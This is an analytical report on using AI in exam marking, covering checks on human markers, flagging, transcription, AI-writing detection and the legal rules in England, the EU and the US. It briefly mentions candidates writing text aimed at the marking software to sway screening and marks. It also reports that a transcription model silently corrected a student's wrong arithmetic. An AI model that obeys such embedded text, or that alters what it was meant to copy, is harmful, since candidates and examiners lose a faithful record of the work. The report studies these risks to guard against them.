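Someone with authority over marking has to decide whether a marker continues, and the machine's figures alone are not enough to justify stopping her. A senior examiner could re-mark some of the responses she marked, without seeing her marks. With a standard deviation of 1.5 marks, re-marking 20 responses gives a standard error of about 0.34, which is too large to confirm a leniency of half a mark. Re-marking 80 would reduce it to 0.17. The exam body may prefer to start with a smaller number and re-mark more only if the result is unclear.

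As with the review of machine marks, the sample should include responses on which the marker and the machine agreed. When the senior examiner confirms a problem, the marker may need more training, and other people may have to re-mark the responses she has already marked. Subtracting half a mark from all her responses would be quicker, but if that figure came from the machine, its marks would help determine results after all.

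The person who reviews a mark also has a formal role. Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work* quotes Ofqual's definition of an assessor as a person who undertakes "marking or the review of marking". Aloisi describes a case that would test this role, in which an examiner and a human reviewer override a machine's mark because it is too high, the candidate gets a lower grade, and her school appeals. He asks whether a person, another AI system or both should hear the appeal, and who should have the final say. If the machine is only a checker, the simplest answer is that a person decides by marking the work afresh, without counting the machine's mark towards the result.

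Williamson wants continuing checks on whether discrepancies affect some groups of candidates more than others. If the machine flags 9 per cent of one group's responses and 6 per cent of everyone else's, the flag rates alone cannot establish whether the markers or the machine caused the difference. The adjudicators' blind marks help to identify the cause. If they confirm the first examiner's mark on 80 per cent of that group's flagged responses, compared with 55 per cent for other candidates, the machine is raising more false alarms about the group. A bias that the machine and the markers share will raise no flags, so the body also needs a blind re-mark of some unflagged responses.

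Before using such a check live, an exam body could test it on known mistakes. It could run the machine on responses whose marks changed after a candidate asked for a review, using the original marks, and count how many the machine flags. It would also need to run the machine on responses whose marks survived a review, to count false alarms. Real markers made these mistakes under real conditions, so they are a harder test than wrong marks planted at random. However, candidates who ask for reviews are not typical, and mistakes that nobody challenged remain unknown.

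## What can a system do in marking without giving a mark?

A machine that checks human markers still has to mark every response, even though its marks never count. Software can also help with marking without giving any marks. It can pick out unusual responses, group similar answers, turn handwriting into text, and help examiners with training and feedback. This work still needs oversight because it can change a result. If a transcript leaves out a line of the League of Nations page, the candidate can lose a mark however good the marker is.

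### Flagging unusual responses

Simple rules can find many unusual responses. Software can count the words, identify the language and measure how much of the text matches the question paper. In 2024 the Texas Education Agency used nine codes for unusual responses, and responses given three of these codes went to a person. The three codes were for responses full of unfamiliar words, responses that a statistical model classed as probably unscorable, and responses with odd machine scores, such as a very short essay that got more than the minimum.

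The other six codes produced automatic zeros that nobody checked, so they were marking decisions and need the same evidence as a sole marker does. Even a code for blank responses can be wrong in a paper exam, where a candidate may have written faintly or continued on a spare sheet.

The amount of work a flag creates is hard to predict. In Texas, the three codes that sent essays to a human reader flagged 10.3 per cent of fifth-grade essays but only 0.6 per cent of seventh-grade ones.

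Originality is harder to detect than copying. Suppose one candidate explains the League's failure through the price of shipping insurance and another writes out a song. Both responses differ from everyone else's, so a measure of difference cannot separate the brilliant one from the irrelevant one. The software should send both to a senior examiner. It may also miss an off-topic essay that uses the expected vocabulary.

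Zhang, Chen and Ruan (2016), in *Evaluating the Advisory Flags and Machine Scoring Difficulty*, studied the warning flags that ETS's e-rater attaches to unusual essays. Some flags identified essays that e-rater was likely to score differently from people more consistently than others did. An examining body should therefore test each flag separately.

Some candidates may write text addressed to the marking software instead of the examiner. If the same language model screens and marks the response, this text may affect both the screening and the mark, so a separate check should come first. But a computing student may have a good reason to discuss such text, so a person should read the response, mark what answers the question, and deal with possible malpractice separately.

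### Why rare cases produce so many false alarms

Suppose that 1 response in 1,000 is a true case of whatever the examining body is looking for. A detector catches 95 per cent of the true cases and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the other responses. Among 100,000 responses, the results are:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True cases | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Other responses | 1,998 | 97,902 | 99,900 |

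The detector raises about 21 false alarms for each true case it finds. Catching all 100 true cases would hardly change that ratio, but halving the rate of false alarms would halve it. Overall accuracy does not help in choosing a detector, because one that never flagged anything would classify 99.9 per cent of these responses correctly, while this one classifies only 98 per cent correctly.

*The Correct Answer Trap* (2026) describes a search for pupils who reached a correct answer through a misconception. Google's Gemma 4 model detected 84 per cent of these cases and wrongly flagged 18 per cent of the pupils whose reasoning was sound. Only 1.6 per cent of responses were true cases. The paper estimates roughly eight false alarms for each case found, though these rates would give about 13. A related paper, *Catching The Correct Answer Trap* (2026), reports 4.3 false alarms per case found for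 its best model. Both papers conclude that such software cannot work without a person.

Giving Gemma 4 the mark scheme reduced its rate of false alarms, which was 25.4 per cent without the scheme, but did not help it find more misconceptions.

### Signs that a candidate is at risk

Occasionally a candidate uses an answer to write about suicide, abuse at home or a plan to hurt somebody. A human marker who reads it can report it, but if a machine marks alone, nobody may read it. In *Concerning Test Response Alerts* (2023), an exhibit for companies bidding to run Washington State's tests, the state's education office (OSPI) asks for software that identifies such responses immediately. It notes that human scorers also learn to spot them. Valencia (2021), in *MTLHealth*, describes a detector built at ACT, the American testing organisation, to support the people who decide whether to alert the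 authorities.

*Using Language Models to Detect Alarming Student Responses* (Ormerod, Patel and Wang, 2023) describes a live system at Cambium Assessment, whose engine marks the Texas tests. The software splits each response into fragments, and a language model rates how alarming each one is. Cambium decides what share of responses its trained reviewers can read and sets the cut-off rating to match. If the reviewers confirm a case, they send the response and the pupil's details to the appropriate authorities.

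True cases make up about 0.012 per cent of responses, or 120 in a million. Ormerod and colleagues tested their language model and an older model based on word counts on 1,000 confirmed cases. Applied to a million responses, their results would give these figures:

| Responses that people read | Cases missed with the word-count model | Cases missed with the language model |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 46 | 4 |
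| 1,000 | 36 | 3 |
| 10,000 | 14 | Fewer than 1 |
| 40,000 | 7 | Fewer than 1 |

With 1,000 responses read, the language model would find about 117 of the 120 cases, with seven or eight false alarms for each case found. Reading another 9,000 would find only two or three more. The extra reading could be worthwhile here, unlike in most quality checks, because one of those pupils may be in immediate danger.

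These catch rates may be overestimates, because reviewers can confirm only cases that somebody has noticed. If earlier versions of the software found most of the 1,000 test cases, the test leaves out the kinds of distress that those versions always missed.

Ormerod and Harris (2018), in *Neural network approach to classifying alarming student responses to online assessment*, treat a missed alarming response as more serious than a false alarm, whose effect they call negligible. That is true only because a person reads the response before anyone contacts the school. Even then, false alarms slow the reviewers down, and schools typically need to hear about a real case within 24 hours. In a test of an earlier version, reviewers read the 200 most alarming responses out of about 200,000 and found 14 true cases. False alarms can arise when bored pupils exaggerate, as in "this test is so boring, kill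 me now", or when an essay on gun control resembles a pupil's talk of getting a gun.

In England's handwritten examinations, software could not look for such signs until someone had scanned and transcribed the page. A human marker might well see the page first, so markers would still need training in what to do.

### Grouping similar answers

Many candidates write much the same thing on short questions. In *Powergrading*, Basu, Jacobs and Vanderwende (2013) used this to save teachers' time. Their software measures how similar the answers are and sorts them into groups and subgroups, so a teacher can mark a whole group with one action. They tested it on 10 questions, each answered by 698 people.

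How much reading is saved by merging identical answers depends heavily on the question. Slides by Basu (2014) show that one question drew 57 different answers and another drew 586. Merging would remove more than nine-tenths of the reading for the first question but only about a sixth for the second, where any larger saving would depend on the software correctly treating different wordings as equivalent.

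*Divide and Correct* (Brooks, Basu, Jacobs and colleagues, 2014) introduces an interface that lets teachers mark large groups of answers at once. Basu reports that 21 people found it faster than an ordinary list, while four found the list faster. These impressions of speed do not show whether the marks were right.

When software groups similar answers, the groups often don't match the marks. *Semi-Supervised Clustering for Short Answer Scoring* reports a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.504 when software formed the groups without human help. Kappa rose to 0.566 when people gave some of their labels before and during the grouping instead of afterwards. Two history answers can be almost identical as text even though one says the United States joined the League of Nations and the other says, correctly, that it never did.

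If a marker reads every answer in a group before approving a shared mark, the software has only put the answers in a convenient order. If she reads only one answer and the software copies her mark to the rest, the software is marking the rest. If she misjudges that one answer in a group of 200, all 200 candidates get the wrong mark. A marker who read the answers one at a time might have noticed her mistake after the first few. However, the mistake is easy to reverse if the examining body has kept a record of the groups.

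Reading a few answers from each group helps to find any that are misplaced. Suppose 20 of the 200 answers in a group do not belong there. A marker who reads ten at random has about a two in three chance of seeing at least one of them, and if she reads 30 the chance is about 97 per cent. Starting with the answers that the software rates as least like the others would be more efficient.

### Turning handwriting and speech into text

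A transcription error changes the response before any marker sees it. Williamson warns that recognition software based on language models can correct apparent mistakes, reorder information, or produce different transcripts of the same page on different runs.

*Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics* (2026) gives an example in which a student wrote that 3 + 2 = 6. OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini corrected the mistake while transcribing the page, so a marker who saw only the transcript would have given credit for correct arithmetic. An instruction not to correct errors prevented this in repeated runs on that page, but according to the paper, unwanted corrections cannot be ruled out entirely. On the League of Nations page, the same kind of correction would give a weak speller unearned marks for spelling.

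Recognition software can also misread work that students have crossed out or corrected. *Grading Assistance for a Handwritten Thermodynamics Exam using Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that the software sometimes transcribed deleted work and sometimes invented text in its place. The paper recommends pencils and erasers, but many institutions require permanent ink so that students cannot alter an exam after getting it back. Scanning the exams before returning them would address that concern. *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026) found that software still misread students' corrections to their multiple-choice answers.

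*Towards Fully Automated Exam Grading* (2026) measured how recognition errors would affect grades on 61 handwritten exams. The preferred setting, which gave the software a weak hint, presumably about the expected answer, missed 14 correct answers and would have lowered three students' grades and raised four. Without the hint, 12 grades would have fallen and none would have risen. The hint seems to have helped the software read some badly written answers, but also to have led it to credit a few students with answers they had not written. The paper considers undeserved credit lenient at worst. That view is too relaxed for an examination that universities use to choose between candidates, because one candidate's undeserved mark can deprive another of a place.

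Software can look for some of its own transcription errors. *EDU-CIRCUIT-HW* (2026) includes rules for this in students' solutions to circuit problems. If one line of the transcript is wrong but the lines before and after it are consistent, the software probably misread that line, because a student's own mistake would normally carry through into the lines that follow. The rule fails if the student makes a mistake and corrects it in later lines without noting the change. It also can't be used on a history essay, which has no chain of values to check.

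Transcribing speech raises the same difficulty in language tests. If a candidate says "he go" and the transcript reads "he goes", the software has removed the error the test is supposed to measure. If it transcribes some accents less accurately, it will also change those candidates' answers more. Markers therefore need the recording as well as the transcript.

### Helping markers with training, feedback and evidence

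Before marking starts, senior examiners choose the responses that other markers will practise on. Software that groups similar answers could give them an example of each common kind, and Basu and colleagues point out that the groups can reveal shared misunderstandings. The likely mistake is to choose only common answers, because markers who practise on those alone won't see an unusual one until live marking.

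The choice of examples can also shift the standard. If every example worth 9 marks is long, markers may learn to expect a 9-mark response to be long. Senior examiners should add unusual responses of their own and agree on all the marks without help from the software.

Colleges and universities may use AI to draft feedback. NCFE holds assessors accountable for the feedback as well as the marks, and requires them to evaluate the AI's output critically. City & Guilds warns that AI assistance could make both marking and feedback worse. The University of Birmingham's *Principles on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools to Support Grading* call for external examiners to see samples of the students' work and the grading decisions when AI supports marking that counts towards a degree.

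Feedback drafted by software can suggest a mark without stating one. In a levels-based mark scheme, a comment such as "some explanation with limited evidence" may almost exactly match the description of one level. An assessor who reads that comment before marking has in effect seen a suggested mark, which can anchor her own. She should decide on the mark before the software drafts any feedback, and then give it her reasons to work from.

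Software that points to relevant passages can also steer a marker. *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* found that the AI gave credit for answers that used the right vocabulary without explaining the underlying mechanism. A passage finder with this weakness might highlight a sentence containing "collective security" and miss a better explanation in plain words. An examining body could test for this by giving markers the same responses with and without the highlights. The test should include responses whose best point lies outside the highlighted passages.

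### AI-written work: evidence, not proof

Detecting AI-written work needs separate treatment because a flag can lead to an accusation of cheating. Ofqual's *Artificial intelligence malpractice and assessment* (2026), an advice note for awarding organisations in England, treats detection tools as "sources of evidence rather than as sole determinants". The note creates no new rules, but it asks organisations to consider false positives, false negatives and how people interpret the output. Ofqual also warns that moderators who concentrate on catching AI use may have less attention for their other work.

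A flag from an AI detector is much weaker evidence when AI wrote few of the pieces being checked. Suppose a detector checks 10,000 pieces of coursework, catches 80 per cent of those written by AI and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the others. If AI wrote 1,000 of them, the detector flags 800 correctly and 180 wrongly, so about 18 per cent of the flagged students are innocent. If AI wrote only 100, the detector flags 80 correctly and 198 wrongly, so about 71 per cent of the flagged students are innocent.

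*Show, Don't TELL* (2026) describes a hypothetical professor who sees the result "95% AI" and immediately accuses the student. That number is not the probability that the student cheated. The paper also notes that detectors do not always perform as well as their published results suggest. It describes students who add typing errors or simplify their writing because they fear a false accusation, which means a detector can affect the work of students it never flags.

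AI-generated essays are easier to detect in supervised writing tests, according to *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026), because the testing organisation knows the questions and has many genuine answers for comparison. But supervision also gives candidates less chance to use AI. The risk of AI use is greater in coursework written over several weeks, where a detector usually has less information to work with.

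An investigator should look for evidence that does not depend on the detector, such as drafts, earlier supervised writing and the student's ability to explain the work. A second detector adds little if it tends to misjudge the same kinds of writing.

### Finding what the software missed

False alarms are fairly easy to count because people review them. Missed cases stay among the responses that nobody reviews. In the example with 100,000 responses, the detector left five true cases among almost 98,000 unflagged ones. Reading 10,000 of those at random would find half a case on average, so a random sample is nearly useless for measuring such rare misses. It works well for common errors, such as misread words. The checks therefore have to differ:

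| Work | Error to look for | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Flagging unusual responses | An unusual answer that the software treats as ordinary, or scores zero | People read a sample of unflagged responses and automatic zeros |
| Risk alerts | A candidate in danger whom the software misses | Staff test known cases, read responses just below the cut-off and record alerts that only markers raised |
| Grouping answers | A mark copied to an answer that does not deserve it | Markers read the least typical answers in each group |
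| Transcription | Words or symbols that the candidate did not write | People compare a random sample of transcripts with the originals |
| Supporting markers | Marks that move towards the software's suggestions | Some markers work without help on the same responses |
| Detecting AI-written work | An honest candidate whom the detector flags, or AI writing that it misses | Staff run the detector on supervised writing and on AI-written answers to the same task |

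Anyone who acts on the software's output also needs the original response. When a reviewer reads the whole essay, an alarming sentence may turn out to be a quotation from a novel. A marker who doubts a word in a transcript should be able to see the scan beside it.

Staff should also compare false alarms across groups of candidates. Suppose a tenth of candidates are second-language writers, and a detector wrongly flags 8 per cent of their honest work but only 1.3 per cent of everyone else's. Its overall rate of false alarms is only about 2 per cent. If a flag just leads to a second reading, the difference may do little harm. But if it starts a malpractice investigation, honest second-language writers are about six times as likely to face one as other honest candidates.

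A difference in missed cases would be more serious with risk alerts, because pupils who describe distress in slang or with unusual spelling might get no help. Ormerod and Harris therefore built their detector's vocabulary from pupils' own writing, and only about 7 per cent of its 1.12 million entries were correctly spelled words.

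## What do the rules require, and who answers for a wrong mark?

If a faulty transcript or a bad machine mark lowers a candidate's grade in England, the organisation that awarded the qualification is responsible, whoever built the software. Ofqual requires these awarding organisations to follow its General Conditions of Recognition, which also limit the roles a machine may take.

### England: a person has to judge

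Ofqual wrote to every awarding organisation in September 2023 to confirm that using AI as the sole marker breaks its rules. It gave two reasons in its 2024 policy. The conditions require human judgement in marking decisions, and bias, inaccuracy and a lack of transparency could make marking unfair. Better evidence could weaken the second reason, which Ofqual bases on precaution. The requirement for human judgement would still apply however accurate AI marking became.

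The first reason is that, under the definition of an assessor in Ofqual's *Section J*, only a person can mark or review marking. Gateway Qualifications concludes that AI therefore cannot be the sole marker. It applies this ban to work that schools and colleges mark themselves, even when they devised the assessment.

Condition H5.1 requires a result to reflect the attainment the learner demonstrated, and H5.2 requires marking to take account of all the admissible evidence they produced. If a transcript drops the last paragraph of the League of Nations page, the mark will not be based on all of that evidence. A careless human marker can also breach these conditions, but an awarding organisation would find it hard to show that it had complied if it could not tell whether its model had used the second half of a response.

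Ofqual's *Section D* requires a qualification, as far as possible, to be valid, reliable, comparable and manageable and to minimise bias, so consistency alone would not satisfy Ofqual either.

Some software can mark alone without breaching the ban. Software marks the listening and reading papers of IELTS, an English-language test that Ofqual regulates, against answer keys set by experts. Ofqual does not treat this software as AI, because it cannot go beyond those fixed rules. An essay-scoring model with fixed weights is harder to classify. It does not change during marking, but nobody wrote down in advance what mark each essay should get, so it probably counts as AI under Ofqual's policy. Ian Bauckham, Ofqual's chief regulator, has since made a similar distinction, warning that AI can go beyond the rules people first set, particularly in cases nobody anticipated, according to Dyson (2026),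 in *More ‘scrutiny’ of coursework plans to protect exams from AI*.

Checking human markers is the role with the clearest support, and Ofqual (2026) also considers AI promising for training them. Bauckham told MPs in January 2026 that AI could detect unexpected patterns in examiners' marking, according to Schools Week's *Ofqual boss ‘signals anxiety’ to DfE about AI in A-level coursework*. Having a person review every machine mark also seems possible, provided the reviewer really judges the work. Averaging a person's mark with a machine's seems possible too, and the 2024 policy sets no minimum weight for the person's mark.

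Routing is much harder to fit within the rules. In New Zealand in May 2026, about 70 per cent of scripts got only a machine's mark. In England, an AI system would be the sole marker of each of those scripts, even if people marked the other 30 per cent. The same applies when people check a sample.

### The July 2026 update, and the case for moving faster

Ofqual updated its policy on 16 July 2026 but kept its five objectives of fairness, validity, security, public confidence and innovation. The 2024 introduction focused on what generative AI had brought into assessment, while the new one also presents AI as a way to improve efficiency and promote growth. Ofqual states that "our regulatory approach remains the same" in a notice reproduced in *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence* by BATOD, an association of teachers of deaf children. The ban on AI as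 a sole marker therefore stays.

In *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update*, the e-Assessment Association argues for moving faster. It says awarding organisations already use AI to support examiners and strengthen quality assurance. It points out that double marking, moderation and standardisation exist because human markers are inconsistent, so nobody should demand perfection from a machine. It wants regulation to develop alongside the evidence without holding back progress.

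Its main example is a project in which AI marks agreed with moderated benchmark marks more than 91 per cent of the time, across tens of thousands of responses. Responses the AI marked with lower confidence went to people. The association does not name the subject or say whether agreement meant the same mark, and 91 per cent would be impressive on history essays but ordinary on one-mark questions. Its members include technology providers, which have an interest in the outcome. Still, the association is right to compare AI with an imperfect human system, and a regulator that allows no live use will have to get its evidence from trials or from other countries.

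Companies that sell marking software see the same gap. RM's *The implications of Ofqual’s AI policy update for digital assessment* describes countries that want to adopt AI marking faster than Ofqual's requirements seem to allow. RM is adding AI marking to its platform.

FE News' *Digital Assessment* reports a survey of awarding organisations in which AI-assisted marking was a priority for over 60 per cent, and 79 per cent thought clear regulatory guidance would help them innovate. Dyson reports that Bauckham has called for laws and regulation that make clear what AI may do and what it "absolutely cannot". Guidance on routing would be a good place to start, since routing offers much of the saving but breaks the present rule.

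### The EU's AI Act, role by role

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, lists systems intended to evaluate learning outcomes as high-risk. These systems are legal, so a machine may mark alone, but the company that supplies the system (the provider) and the organisation that uses it (the deployer) both have duties. The Act can also cover an examining body outside the EU if the system's output is for use inside it.

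These duties were set to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems on this list.

Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. The provider can rely on any one of four conditions:

- The system performs a narrow procedural task.
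- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
- It detects patterns in decisions, or deviations from earlier patterns, and does not replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review.
- It performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

The Act's preamble gives examples such as sorting documents, polishing the language of a finished draft and translating text. Its example for the third condition is software that checks afterwards whether a teacher has departed from her usual grading pattern.

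None of these exceptions applies if the system profiles people. Profiling means automatically using personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as her performance at work. Software that calculates how generous a named examiner has been over 200 responses evaluates the examiner, whereas software that flags a doubtful mark on one response evaluates only that mark. The Act separately lists systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance, so a tool that evaluates examiners could be high-risk because of its effect on them, even if it never harmed a candidate.

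A broad reading of profiling would include any system that estimates a candidate's ability from her writing, so a checking tool that marks every response would lose its exemption. On a narrower reading, the software evaluates the answer, not the person who wrote it. The preamble's grading example fits the narrower reading better.

The table applies the Act's wording to each role. Article 6(5) requires the European Commission to issue guidelines with practical examples by February 2026, but the Commission missed that deadline. Providers should therefore treat these classifications as provisional.

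| Role of the system | Likely status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sole marker, with or without sample checks | High-risk | The machine's mark determines the result |
| Marks most responses and routes the rest | High-risk | The machine's mark stands for most candidates |
| Suggests a mark for a person to review | High-risk | The suggestion can influence the reviewer's mark |
| Marks part of the scheme, or contributes to an average | High-risk | The machine's mark forms part of the result |
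| Flags a person's mark for a second reading | Probably exempt | It detects a deviation, and only a person can change the mark |
| Builds a record of each marker's leniency | Probably high-risk | It evaluates a person's performance at work |
| Transcribes a page or puts answers in order | Probably exempt | The task is procedural or preparatory |
| Copies one mark to a group of similar answers | High-risk | The software decides which candidates get that mark |
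| Tidies an examiner's comments after she has marked | Probably exempt | It improves work that a person has completed |

The case for exempting transcription is weaker than it looks. Software that turns "3 + 2 = 6" into correct arithmetic materially influences the mark, even though it is only meant to copy. A provider that relies on an exemption has to document its assessment before putting the system on the market, and for transcription that assessment should include error rates.

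A fixed answer key probably falls outside the Act, because the preamble excludes from its definition of AI any software that only carries out rules written by people. Ofqual takes a similar position.

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. The experiments on people who review machine marks suggest that awareness alone will not be enough to prevent this bias.

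Article 26 covers the deployer, which here is usually the examining body. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, suspend its use if it presents a serious risk, and tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps to make decisions about them. Neither article requires a person to read every response, so an arrangement that breaks Ofqual's rules could still comply with the AI Act.

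An examining body can also become a provider. If it marks examinations by giving a general-purpose language model a mark scheme, it changes the model's purpose to a high-risk one. This is the cheapest way to build a marking system, but it could bring the heaviest legal obligations, because under Article 25 the examining body then takes on the provider's duties, including technical documentation and risk management.

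### Automated decisions about a person

Data-protection law also applies, because a candidate's script is personal data. Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, wanted to see an examination he had failed, and in 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that his answers and any comments the examiner had made on them were his personal data.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation can still make such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, the person explicitly consents, or a law with suitable safeguards authorises it. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

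A grade that decides university admission surely has a significant effect. A single mark may have that effect only for a candidate on a grade boundary. But an examining body cannot know who those candidates are until it has added up the marks, so it should plan as if any mark could matter.

Adding a person at the end does not necessarily take a decision outside Article 22. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scored how likely people were to repay their debts and passed the scores to banks. After a bank refused one woman a loan, SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. In 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it. Otherwise the woman could have lost her protection, because the bank did not know how SCHUFA had arrived at the score.

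The Court's case was about credit, but its reasoning also applies to marking. If a machine suggests 6 out of 12 and the reviewer approves nearly everything she sees, the examining body draws strongly on the machine's mark. The examining body does not draw strongly on the mark if it only uses it to decide whether a second person should read the page. A combined mark lies between these cases, and the SCHUFA judgment sets no maximum percentage for the machine's share.

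SCHUFA also made its own decisions about how to use people's data. A marking supplier more often processes responses on the examining body's instructions, in which case the body remains responsible to the candidate under data-protection law.

The United Kingdom has since loosened its version of Article 22. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". When judging whether involvement was meaningful, organisations must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling. Ministers can add detail through regulations. Until they do, signs of a serious review, such as a reviewer having enough time, the original response and the authority to change the mark, are sensible evidence of meaningful involvement.

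UK law now generally permits significant automated decisions if the organisation informs the person affected and lets her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits apply when the decision relies on sensitive data, such as information about health or religion. Essays can contain such information, for example when a candidate writes about her illness in an English examination, and an examining body that wants a machine to mark alone would have to deal with these cases.

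Data-protection law also covers software that Ofqual does not regard as AI. The UK's data-protection regulator has used an exam board's automated marking of multiple-choice papers as an example of automated decision-making. An AI system that marked essays as the sole marker could comply with data-protection law and still breach Ofqual's conditions.

### Contracts and standards in the United States

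No federal statute in the United States sorts marking systems by role the way the AI Act does. State education agencies decide how to use the systems and write the terms into their contracts. Texas set its own criteria for agreement between machine and human scores, and Washington put its requirements for detecting pupils at risk in its bidding documents. The federal education department reviews the technical quality of state tests but does not mark them or choose the machine's role.

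Professional standards fill some of the gap. Three American associations published the current *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* in 2014. Under these standards, a testing organisation that uses an algorithm to score complex responses should document what responses at each score level look like, along with the theory and evidence behind the algorithm. The standards are not law, but agencies can make them binding by contract.

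This system lets a state change its routing rules from year to year without waiting for a regulator. The drawback is that the agency that chooses the machine also chooses the test the machine must pass. A pupil's chance of having a person read her work depends on her state, and a language-test candidate's depends on the company's terms.

### Who answers when the software fails

The best recent account of responsibility for automated marking is Ofqual's *Notice of a Monetary Penalty in respect of Cambridge English* (2026). Cambridge English, the University of Cambridge's language-testing body, issued wrong IELTS results for just over two years. The faults affected on-screen questions in which candidates chose words from a list to fill gaps in a sentence. Answer keys sometimes reached the marking system in the wrong order, so it checked correct words against the key for another gap. The system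 also gave zero to some correct answers because they contained an accent or umlaut, which it should have ignored.

Of almost 7.8 million tests, 93,865 (about 1.2 per cent) contained a wrong mark, and 63,216 had a wrong result on a component or overall. Cambridge English found the faults only in September 2025, when it fixed its error monitoring. If people had checked 500 randomly chosen tests against the correct answers, they would have found about six with a wrong mark on average, and the chance of finding none would have been about one in 400.

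Ofqual held Cambridge English responsible for the software failures, judging that they were entirely within the organisation's control. An independent audit traced the faults to a modernisation programme that began in 2019 and had poor documentation, too little testing and too few resources. Ofqual found breaches of its conditions on capacity, identifying risks and accurate marking. Camden (2026) points out in *Cambridge fined £875k for automated test blunder* that three organisations jointly own IELTS, but Ofqual fined the one it had recognised.

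The fine was £875,000, or about £14 for each person with a wrong result. Cambridge English spent more than £6 million on putting things right, or about £96 each. It had already given Ofqual assurances about its answer keys in 2020, after earlier marking problems. Under the new undertaking published by Ofqual (2026), it must report progress every two months and have its responsible officer sign a statement of assurance by 30 October 2027.

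A supplier answers mainly to its customer, the awarding organisation. Ofqual's conditions allow an awarding organisation to use other companies, but it must make sure that the arrangements let it comply with the conditions, and it must monitor and enforce those arrangements. Besides price and uptime, the contract therefore has to cover access to test results and logs, advance notice of updates, prompt reports of faults, and help with re-marking. It should also settle who pays when something goes wrong, because a supplier whose liability is limited to refunding its fee has little to lose from a fault that costs its customer millions.

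Under the AI Act, the provider will also answer to regulators for a high-risk system's design, but this does not give a candidate an easy claim against the provider. The EU's revised product liability rules, due to apply from December 2026, cover software, but they provide compensation only for injury, damaged property and lost data, not for a lost university place.

A marker's responsibility should depend on what she could control. Suppose a machine suggests 6 for a page that deserves 9, and the marker approves it. If she had four minutes, the full page and proper training, her supervisor can fairly criticise her. But if the awarding organisation gave her one minute for each page, it caused the error by setting a pace at which nobody could review properly. An unreadable transcript could be the fault of the supplier or the awarding organisation, depending on who accepted the software after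 testing. Deciding who was at fault should not delay correcting the mark, because the awarding organisation owes the candidate an accurate result in every case.

### What candidates should know, and what to keep

Candidates should know before they enter an examination whether a machine can determine their mark. Tes reports Ofqual's argument that students currently have a legitimate expectation that trained examiners will mark their work with practised judgement. An examining body that lets a machine determine marks without clear notice breaks that expectation, even if the marks are accurate.

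A useful notice would state whether a person reads each response, whether the machine's mark counts, what sends a response to a person, and how to ask for a human marker. A general statement that "AI and human experts work together" is too vague, because it would fit almost every role in automated marking. The notice does not need to include the exact confidence threshold, which could help people exploit the system.

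The GDPR requires organisations to tell people about solely automated decisions and to give meaningful information about the logic involved. From December 2027, when a high-risk system plays a role in a decision that significantly affects someone, the AI Act will also entitle that person to an explanation of the system's role and the decision's main elements. An explanation of a mark ought to include where the response met the mark scheme's requirements and where it didn't. It should come from someone competent, not from a language model's own rationale.

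Records make such an explanation possible. Ofqual's *Interpretation and Definitions (Condition TQ23)* lists the marked material for technical qualifications as the learner's evidence, the record of the assessor's marks and any comments she made. An automated system needs more than this. The body should also keep:

- the original scan or recording, with any transcript the machine marked
- the version of the model, its settings and any prompt
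- the machine's mark, its confidence and any flags
- each human mark, who gave it, when, and whether she had seen the machine's
- the reason for any change after that.

An examining body should keep marking records for at least as long as people can challenge a result, and preferably for as long as universities and immigration authorities still rely on it. The AI Act generally requires deployers to keep logs for at least six months. The IELTS faults lasted just over two years, so logs kept for six months would have covered only the last part of that time. Data-protection law limits how long anyone may keep personal data, so the body has to justify the period it chooses.

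### A review by someone new

The Joint Council for Qualifications (JCQ), which represents the large examining bodies in the UK, sets common arrangements for challenging a result. JCQ's *Post results* covers clerical re-checks, reviews of marking, appeals and access to scripts. A clerical re-check looks for mistakes such as an unmarked page or a wrong total. When marking is automated, the re-check should also check that the machine received the whole response and that the transcript matches it.

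In a review of marking, a person has to look at the response itself. Running the same model again is not enough, because it will probably repeat its mistake, and if a generative model does give a different mark, the change may be due to chance. A second model is more independent, but in England it can't legally replace the person either, because reviewing marking, like marking itself, is an assessor's job.

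The reviewer must also be independent of the first mark. Between 2016 and 2018, some reviewers at the exam board AQA had marked the same work the first time. Ofqual's *Regulatory actions against AQA* records a planned penalty of £350,000, and £735,750 in compensation to schools and colleges, over the board's reviews in that period. In August 2026 Ofqual fined EAL, which awards apprenticeship qualifications, £150,000 for failures that included not following its appeals policy in a way that guaranteed impartiality. Ofqual found no evidence that this had changed the outcome of any appeal, but EAL was still required to run a fair process.

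For automated marking, this rules out a reviewer who approved the machine's original suggestion. It should also rule out anyone who works for the supplier, because they would have an interest in finding that the system worked. An engineer can give evidence about a fault, but a subject expert with no stake in the system should decide the mark.

Under existing review rules, a reviewer of a GCSE or A-level response may change a mark only to correct an error, and may not replace one reasonable judgement with another. Ofqual's *GCE qualification level guidance* confirms that this rule applies to all GCSEs, AS and A levels. If an examiner gives 8 marks to a student's page on the League of Nations and the reviewer would have given 9, the 8 stands as long as both marks are reasonable.

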